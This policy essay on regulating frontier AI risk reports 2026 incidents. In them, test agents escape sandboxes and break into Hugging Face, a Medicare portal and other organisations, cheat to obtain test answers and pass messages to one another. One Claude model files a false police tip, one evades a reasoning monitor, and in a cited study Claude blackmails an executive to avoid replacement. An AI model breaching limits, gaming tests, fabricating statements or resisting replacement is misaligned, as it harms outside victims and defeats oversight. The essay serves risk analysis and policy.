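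Some malfunctions in consumer AI products come to light quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and bad ideas. The company's tests had looked good, but users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. Far fewer people can notice a fault in an agent that works alone inside a company than in a chatbot with millions of users.

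The chatbot cases strongly support duties towards users, especially children, and California passed a separate law on companion chatbots in 2025. They offer weaker support for a rule about catastrophe. Under SB 53's single-incident rule, a series of individual deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people died.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident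 disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers download. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI later said its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff linked the alert to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and on 21 July the company told Hugging Face and the public. The first news reports were more favorable to OpenAI. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face, which had already contained it. But OpenAI's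 own timeline, published in August, puts its alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Details came out slowly. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack. On 27 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. An independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, came out the same day. A regulator without investigative powers of its own would have waited 48 days from the start of the attack for a proper account of its causes.

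OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team observed agents getting unauthorised internet access and leaving messages for one another. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the people leading that response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. OpenAI disclosed the problem publicly eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet.

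OpenAI's explanation of the causes is more useful to a regulator than the technical details of the attack. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that might have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the answers they already had would not earn full marks. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but added that the goal was still to find a solution. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and federal bills followed. Whether California's law required a report depends on the law's definitions.

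### Other agents, other victims

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays within the government, in addition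 to OpenAI's.

In September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. By 16 October, 19 cases had been published, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public therefore learned of most of them three to five months after they happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched records of 141,006 past test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In the most serious case, a model accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real computers. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to contact the third when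 it published. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did this in nine of 43 runs, and that all nine affected real people or organisations.

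Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

One of those forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information about a homicide and, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it,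 so it did almost no harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police were still angry, because unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. A more plausible tip might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

### How late the news arrives

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who raised the alarm | When the victim learned | When the public learned |
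|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Within days; whose agents they were, on 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | June | OpenAI | September | September |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | Anthropic | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | Anthropic | By 9 September | 9 September |

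Only Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, caught the intruder on its own. The other victims depended on a developer to search its records and tell them. Anthropic began searching on 23 July because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own incident two days earlier, and it found the January break-in only while gathering records for METR to examine. If neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had noticed anything in July, Anthropic would have had no particular reason to search, and its four incidents might still be unknown.

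During these delays, victims who do not know about a break-in cannot replace stolen passwords, and other developers miss a chance to avoid the same mistake. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened six months before the Hugging Face attack, so prompt detection and publication could have led OpenAI to check its test environment before July.

A regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure will therefore learn of incidents late, but a duty to report would not by itself remove all of the delay. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and published them six days later, well within the 15 days that California allows after discovery. Almost all of the delay came before discovery. OpenAI had a related difficulty with its July incident, because one team had seen part of the problem in May but the relevant managers had not understood it. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company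 little reason to look harder for incidents unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents.

Voluntary reporting also makes the companies that disclose the most look the most dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all the detailed cases here. A competitor that has published nothing may have safer models, or it may not have looked for problems.

### Configuration errors with small effects?

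The same record can be read in a much less alarming way. In July Anthropic argued that its first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people intend. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests. A model told to attack everything in a simulated network therefore attacked some real computers that it could reach. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, which the company said would have blocked the behaviour.

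Parts of the Hugging Face record fit this reading too. Forlini reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account concluded that the agent was not trying to break things. Nobody died in any of the agent incidents, and no essential service stopped. The companies published embarrassing facts about themselves, and Anthropic paid for a search that nobody had ordered. On this view, the right response to the incidents is to build better-sealed test environments, which developers already have strong commercial reasons to do.

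Anthropic has since retreated from much of this. It wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the target was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In July, it had seemed reassuring that the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but the model carried on in most of the reruns.

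The earlier interpretation had meanwhile reached legislators. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that explanation. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Legislators who relied on the letter would have been relying on the developer's first impression of its own product, formed within days.

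Misconfiguration also poorly explains the other two main cases. When Mythos 5 exceeded its limits, it had internet access because AISI had deliberately switched it on, as was its normal practice at the time. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they found a way onto it. Both organisations could have built stronger barriers, but a model that stays within its limits only when the barrier is perfect is still malfunctioning.

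A better argument is that the harm has been small in every agent incident so far, which should temper any claim that a catastrophe nearly happened. But this was partly luck. The false tip went to a website with a spam filter, and Claude's harmful software stayed online for only about an hour because its host removed it automatically. Even if every incident were a simple configuration error, that would not settle whether to regulate, since ordinary safety law deals with careless set-up all the time. It would mainly affect what the rule requires, favouring secure testing and monitoring.

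### Why staged tests and real incidents carry different weight

In a staged test, researchers invent a situation and see what the model does. They can run the test hundreds of times, change one detail, and compare models, all without hurting anyone. Anthropic's alignment researchers say such case studies are meant to find concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats, such as an agent that alters records or hides a change to code, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Such a test can prove that a behaviour is possible. Its weakness is that the model may recognise the situation as a test.

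A test's result can change greatly depending on whether the model thinks the situation is real. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested. Later models were harder to fool. Willison (2025) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded version of these tests. The model often remarked that the scenarios were artificial, so Anthropic did not trust its good behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

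Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic considers the blackmail behaviour fully removed from its newer models. Blackmail and inventing a witness statement are different failures, so a model that passes tests for blackmail can still invent a statement. Nobody had thought to test whether a model practising on web pages would fill in a police form.

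A real incident, by contrast, proves that the behaviour can occur outside an invented story and affect actual people. But it happens once, under unusual conditions, so regulators can't infer a general rate from it. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21 percent of runs in AISI's test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's search covered several models and many runs that may never have reached the internet, whereas AISI gave one model open internet access and a hard task. A regulator could not use either figure to estimate how often Claude misbehaves for paying customers.

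The 2026 break-ins are hard to classify because they began as staged tests and became real when the models reached outside systems. They are good evidence about what happens when a developer tests a powerful model in a poorly isolated environment, but weaker evidence about public products, which have more safeguards and are rarely told to hack something.

Researchers learn most by combining evidence from real incidents with simulations. After its incidents, Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 case and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent may overstate how often they would harm a real victim. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this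 serious. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

### How far outside reviewers can rule danger out

Past incidents cannot show that a model is safe, so developers have started to publish arguments that it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known misbehaviour should do little harm, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that the company doesn't know about. The last conclusion rests on four claims, about earlier models, deliberately hostile training experiments, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges that each claim makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat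 unlikely".

Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they add much less if a single error affects them all. For example, if models behave well whenever they detect a test, this could distort both the record of earlier models and the results for the current one. Anthropic lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

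METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A more capable model would therefore remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low, even if Anthropic's safeguards and training stayed as good as before.

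The review was also light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who had read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view.

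Better access to company data helps reviewers assess risk. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive private data about how much its models speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so this kind of review can cover several competitors at once.

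Reviewers cannot check a danger that the developer overlooked and left out of the records it hands over. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, did not cover the platforms on which contractors talk to its models, where filters against biological weapons requests had been off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused real danger, but concluded that other unknown gaps of the same kind were more likely than it had thought.

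Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Good scores may only show that training has taught a model to pass the tests. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even over a few months. The evidence establishes that agents break into real systems against their developers' wishes and that they have done little damage so far, but it is too thin to support a reliable estimate of the probability of a disaster, whether high or low.

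## Estimating likelihood, severity and what AI adds

Regulators often have to decide on a rule before anyone can put a reliable probability on a disaster. They can estimate marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it, instead of absolute risk, which is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the underlying probabilities. For example, a regulator may be unable to predict how many hospitals criminals will attack next year but still have decent evidence that a model doubles each attack's chance of success.

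Marginal risk is also more useful to regulators, because a rule about AI models can remove only the risk that the models add. If a criminal can find the same instructions in a library, restricting the model achieves very little.

### Measuring what a model adds

Experts had advised California's legislators to take this approach. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics how the state should govern advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society is used to from older technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly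 available elsewhere in a similar form.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk. It was designed for open-weight models, but most of it works for any model. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and by what means. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because a model may not help equally with finding software flaws and writing malware. The analyst then estimates how much of the harm would happen without the model, and considers whether existing defences would also stop the extra attempts. An email filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. After these steps, the analyst measures the difference the model makes. The analyst also considers how easily new defences could reduce the added risk, and states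 the assumptions behind the estimate.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats, and judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images and low for the automated discovery of software flaws. People had been making fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, and users of a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But someone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no special skill can then use it on a laptop or a phone, and nobody can recall the software. For software flaws, attackers already had tools to automate the search, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

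The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The NCSC's warnings and AISI's Zero Energy results make that assumption doubtful, so regulators should not rely on the finding. The method remains more useful than the finding because anyone can see which step to redo.

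Few studies go through all the steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. The six may have reached the right conclusions, but on their own they did not show that open models added any risk. More than two years later, most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Uplift trials make this comparison, but only for how well a person performs a task. They leave out how many people will attempt misuse and what would stop them outside the laboratory.

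Bommasani and colleagues, who advise focusing on marginal risk, accept simulations, modelling and historical comparisons as evidence, so their advice does not require waiting for proven harm. They observe that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

### When the baseline rises

Estimates of what AI adds to a risk depend heavily on the baseline. An analyst can compare a new model with a world without modern AI, the models available at a fixed date, the developer's previous model, or whatever a competitor has already released.

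Comparing a new model only with recent ones can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose that each new release raises the yearly chance of some disaster by a tenth. No single release looks alarming next to the one before, but after 20 releases the chance is almost seven times what it was. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that judging each open-weight release against the last one would be "a slippery slope".

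Companies already make such comparisons. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had safety frameworks that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the rival. This is reasonable up to a point, because a strict safeguard on OpenAI's model may prevent very little if criminals can switch to the rival's.

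Williams and colleagues argue that this reasoning can fail in several ways. A company rarely knows enough about a rival's model and its safeguards to make the comparison. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds harm even if its model is no worse than the first company's. Criminals can combine two models to do what neither model could do alone. One reckless release could also prompt several companies to relax their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

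Another problem arises when several developers create the same danger. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, illustrated it with a hypothetical race to build superintelligent AI. The chance of disaster is 89.28 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so each of the three could truthfully claim to add less than three percentage points. That is how much one company would reduce the risk by dropping out alone. But a regulator can restrain all three, so it should count the total risk they create.

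The usual reply is to keep marginal risk but be stricter about the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world before or after modern AI, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. California's wording helps here, since search engines are older than chatbots. However, a baseline fixed in 2022 gets less realistic every year as defences and habits change, and it cannot show whether restricting one particular model would still prevent anything. Regulators therefore need a fixed baseline to decide whether frontier models as a group justify a rule, and a current baseline to help decide whether an extra duty on one developer would do any good.

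Regulators in other industries also limit total risk. A common principle in European transport is that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which permits no added risk. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the British limits for nuclear plants, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Nobody could yet show convincingly that an AI model met a similar limit, although the limit itself would be easy to write down.

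### Splitting a harm into steps

An overall probability is hard to guess, so analysts build a risk model, which divides the route to a harm into steps and gives each step its own probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a version from the research group SaferAI. They calculate risk as a product of three terms:

risk = how often someone starts an attack × the chance that the whole chain succeeds × the harm if it does

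If every step is necessary, the chance that the chain succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps. Suppose an attacker must get into a network (a 50 percent chance), gain an administrator's powers (40 percent), avoid detection (20 percent) and copy the data (50 percent). The attack then has a 2 percent chance of success. A model that doubles the attacker's chance of avoiding detection doubles the overall chance to 4 percent. Help with an easy step matters much less, because even perfect help with a step that already works 85 percent of the time would raise the overall chance by less than a fifth. SaferAI's researchers do not ask experts to estimate AI's effect on such steps.

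Each probability has to take account of the steps before it. Suppose one attacker in ten can get past the first barrier and one in ten can get past the second. If the two abilities are unrelated, only one attacker in a hundred passes both. But if the same skilled tenth can pass either barrier, one in ten passes both, and multiplying the two figures would underestimate the risk tenfold.

Few of these probabilities are on record, so analysts ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that American nuclear regulators do the same. In SaferAI's method, researchers first choose realistic combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and use historical cases to estimate the risk without AI. They then show experts a task from a standard test of AI ability and ask how the chance of success at a given step of the attack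 would change if attackers had a model that could do the task. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and may revise them. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible results.

To check the baseline figures, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks for comparison.

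### A worked example with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented and describe no real threat. Suppose that people make 20 attempts a year to cause some disaster. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success, and with the model the chance is 0.05 percent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance per attempt and n is the number of attempts. Without the model, this comes to about 0.2 percent. With it, the result is about 1.0 percent, so the model adds 0.8 percentage points a year. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, that is an average of 80 additional deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die.

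The model has made a disaster five times as likely, but the disaster is still improbable. Advocates on each side will probably cite only the figure that suits them, so regulators should insist on seeing both the relative increase and the absolute probability.

When the inputs are guesses, any one of them could well be off by a factor of ten. The table changes one input at a time and holds the rest constant.

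| Input changed | Yearly chance without the model | Yearly chance with the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8 points |
| 2 attempts a year | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| 200 attempts a year | 2.0% | 9.5% | 7.5 points |
| 0.5% success with the model | 0.2% | 9.5% | 9.3 points |
| 0.001% success without the model | 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.98 points |
| 0.1% success without the model | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 points |

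Setting the baseline too low distorts the result far more than setting it too high. If the analyst has set it ten times too high, correcting it hardly changes the result, because the model already accounted for most of the risk. If it is ten times too low, the correction reverses the conclusion, and the model appears to make attackers less likely to succeed. In practice, this would be a sign that the analyst needed to re-estimate both success rates.

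A model can also change the number of attempts. If its help encouraged twice as many people to try, there would be 40 attempts a year with the model, and it would add 1.8 points instead of 0.8. A trial that measured only success rates would not detect this increase.

Uncertainty about the number of attempts also raises the average estimate of the added risk. Suppose the analyst thinks 2, 20 and 200 attempts a year are equally likely. The middle estimate is still 0.8 points, but the average of the three is 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the 200-attempt case. A regulator who sees only the middle estimate will therefore underestimate the expected harm.

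### Estimates for cyberattacks and epidemics

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected yearly damage from seven of them. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, where models can write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Estimated damage fell for the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. AI tools may hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to how they produced the estimates.

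Human experts estimated AI's effect on only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against smaller businesses. Collecting such estimates takes weeks or months, and nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For the other kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the parts of five cybersecurity experts. When the human and simulated experts assessed the same ransomware attacks, they mostly agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

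Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. The figures for current AI are also more than a year old, and AISI has since tested much stronger models. The exercise is still useful because it shows where experts disagree. If they agree about how often attacks succeed but not about how many people will attack, more model testing will not resolve the disagreement, and a regulator would do better to fund research on criminals.

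Researchers have made similar estimates for biology. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how Righetti combined historical studies, expert opinion and forecasts to turn capability test results into estimates of how likely bioterrorism is and how much damage it would do.

The largest survey of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent. When the institute asked the experts to suppose that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose to 1.5 percent. The generalists gave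 similar answers. With at least 100,000 deaths in such an epidemic, the increase of 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

Most participants thought that AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5 percent now, because some might take the early result as a sign of rapid progress and raise their estimates, while others might decide that the test was less demanding than they had assumed. Experts who misjudged the date by five years or more may also have overestimated or underestimated the danger.

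The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent without the safeguards. That fell to 0.4 percent if developers protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

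That estimate supports government action, but it does not show how much developers would achieve alone, because the 0.4 percent figure assumes that the DNA companies act too. The scenario also goes far beyond the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which few novices succeeded with or without a model.

### Why loss of control fits the method badly

SaferAI's researchers want to extend their method to loss of control, but they acknowledge that it has no baseline in the usual sense. This risk cannot exist without AI, so all of it counts as added risk. The regulator therefore loses the main advantage of using marginal risk, which is that comparisons are easier to make than absolute estimates.

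No AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping control, but frontier agents are too new for this to be strong evidence that the risk is low. Even if the yearly risk were 63 percent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going three years without a catastrophe. The next models will also be more capable than the ones this record covers.

Analysts also have no settled chain of steps for how an AI agent might cause harm, as they do for cyberattacks, whose familiar stages are listed in a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. An agent might copy itself to outside servers, sabotage safety research, acquire money or persuade an employee to help it, but nobody knows which of these routes are realistic or whether the list is complete. Analysts could start from the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues list: a misguided goal, capability and opportunity. However, a more capable model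 may be better at creating its own opportunities and at hiding its goals from testers, so the conditions are not independent, and multiplying separate estimates of them could badly understate the danger.

The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about the early steps. Regulators can ask how often agents leave their test environments and how long people take to notice. The later steps, from a break-in to a catastrophe that people cannot stop, remain guesswork. The result depends mostly on these later steps, though a long calculation can obscure this.

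Developers can instead offer a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. But the uncertainty in each of its claims still compounds. If the argument needs five independent claims to be true, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is only 59 percent.

### Rare disasters and the case against numbers

For some harms, a few extreme events account for most of the losses. A hazard might kill ten people in an ordinary year and a million people in one year in a thousand. The long-run average would be about 1,010 deaths a year, but a 50-year record would have a 95 percent chance of containing only ordinary years, and in that case an analyst relying on it would estimate an average of ten.

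Risk models can contain the same mistake. Murray and colleagues concede that theirs probably underestimates the total when losses follow such a pattern, because they ask experts about averages rather than the full range of outcomes. They recommend modelling the extreme cases separately. Their scenarios also lean towards past kinds of attack, which may be sensible for a one-year forecast but leaves out new kinds. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn that their method cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of.

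Some critics conclude that regulators should rely less on calculation. In a law review article on "algorithmic black swans", the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Policymakers can easily end up treating an unquantified harm as zero. Kolt recommends giving worst-case outcomes more weight when regulators compare a rule's benefits with its costs. But people can imagine a terrible worst case for almost any technology, so regulators would still need to judge how plausible each one is.

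Numbers can also mislead. A figure such as 1.5 percent looks like a measurement even when it is the median of 46 opinions, and people may keep citing it long after its assumptions no longer hold. If a law set a numerical limit, developers would also have a strong incentive to choose favourable inputs, and the worked example shows how much a single input can change the estimate.

The best argument for numerical estimates is that people can check them. If modellers predict a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise, they have to explain why, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is very hard to refute. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, calls on AI companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to publish their estimates for others to criticise. MIRI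 expects that the estimates would prove poorly justified.

A regulator who declines to give a number still makes a judgement, because acting, or deciding not to, implicitly treats the risk as large or small. The regulator can also state the risk less precisely. Some researchers whom Murray and colleagues cite sort risks into broad bands, each covering a range of probabilities. For the invented disaster above, "between 0.1 and 10 points a year, depending mainly on how many people try" would be more honest than "0.8 points", and the regulator could see from it what to investigate next.

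## Deciding which harms need a compulsory rule

A serious risk does not by itself justify a compulsory rule, because the threat of prison, lawsuits, lost customers or higher insurance premiums may already keep it in check. A regulator has to ask what a rule would add, and the answer is different for a phone call that uses a cloned voice, a chatbot that gives bad advice and an agent that breaks into a government portal.

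### Lawsuits compared with rules

The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which compares two ways of making companies careful. Liability makes a company pay damages after it has hurt somebody, while regulation tells it beforehand what precautions to take. Which works better depends on whether the state or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

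In *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), he writes the total expected cost of a risky activity as

x + p(x)h

where x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. A company that always pays for the harm it causes bears exactly this cost, so it has reason to choose the precautions that are best for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $2 million of testing would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. The testing saves the company an average of $4 million in damages. It will pay for the testing, and no official needs to understand the technology.

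The incentive fails if the company has only $30 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the testing saves it $1.2 million on average and is not worth buying. The incentive also fails if only one victim in four sues successfully, because the testing then saves the company $1 million on average. Courts could make up for the missing lawsuits by multiplying the damages by four, as Shavell suggests, but then the company would need $400 million to pay them.

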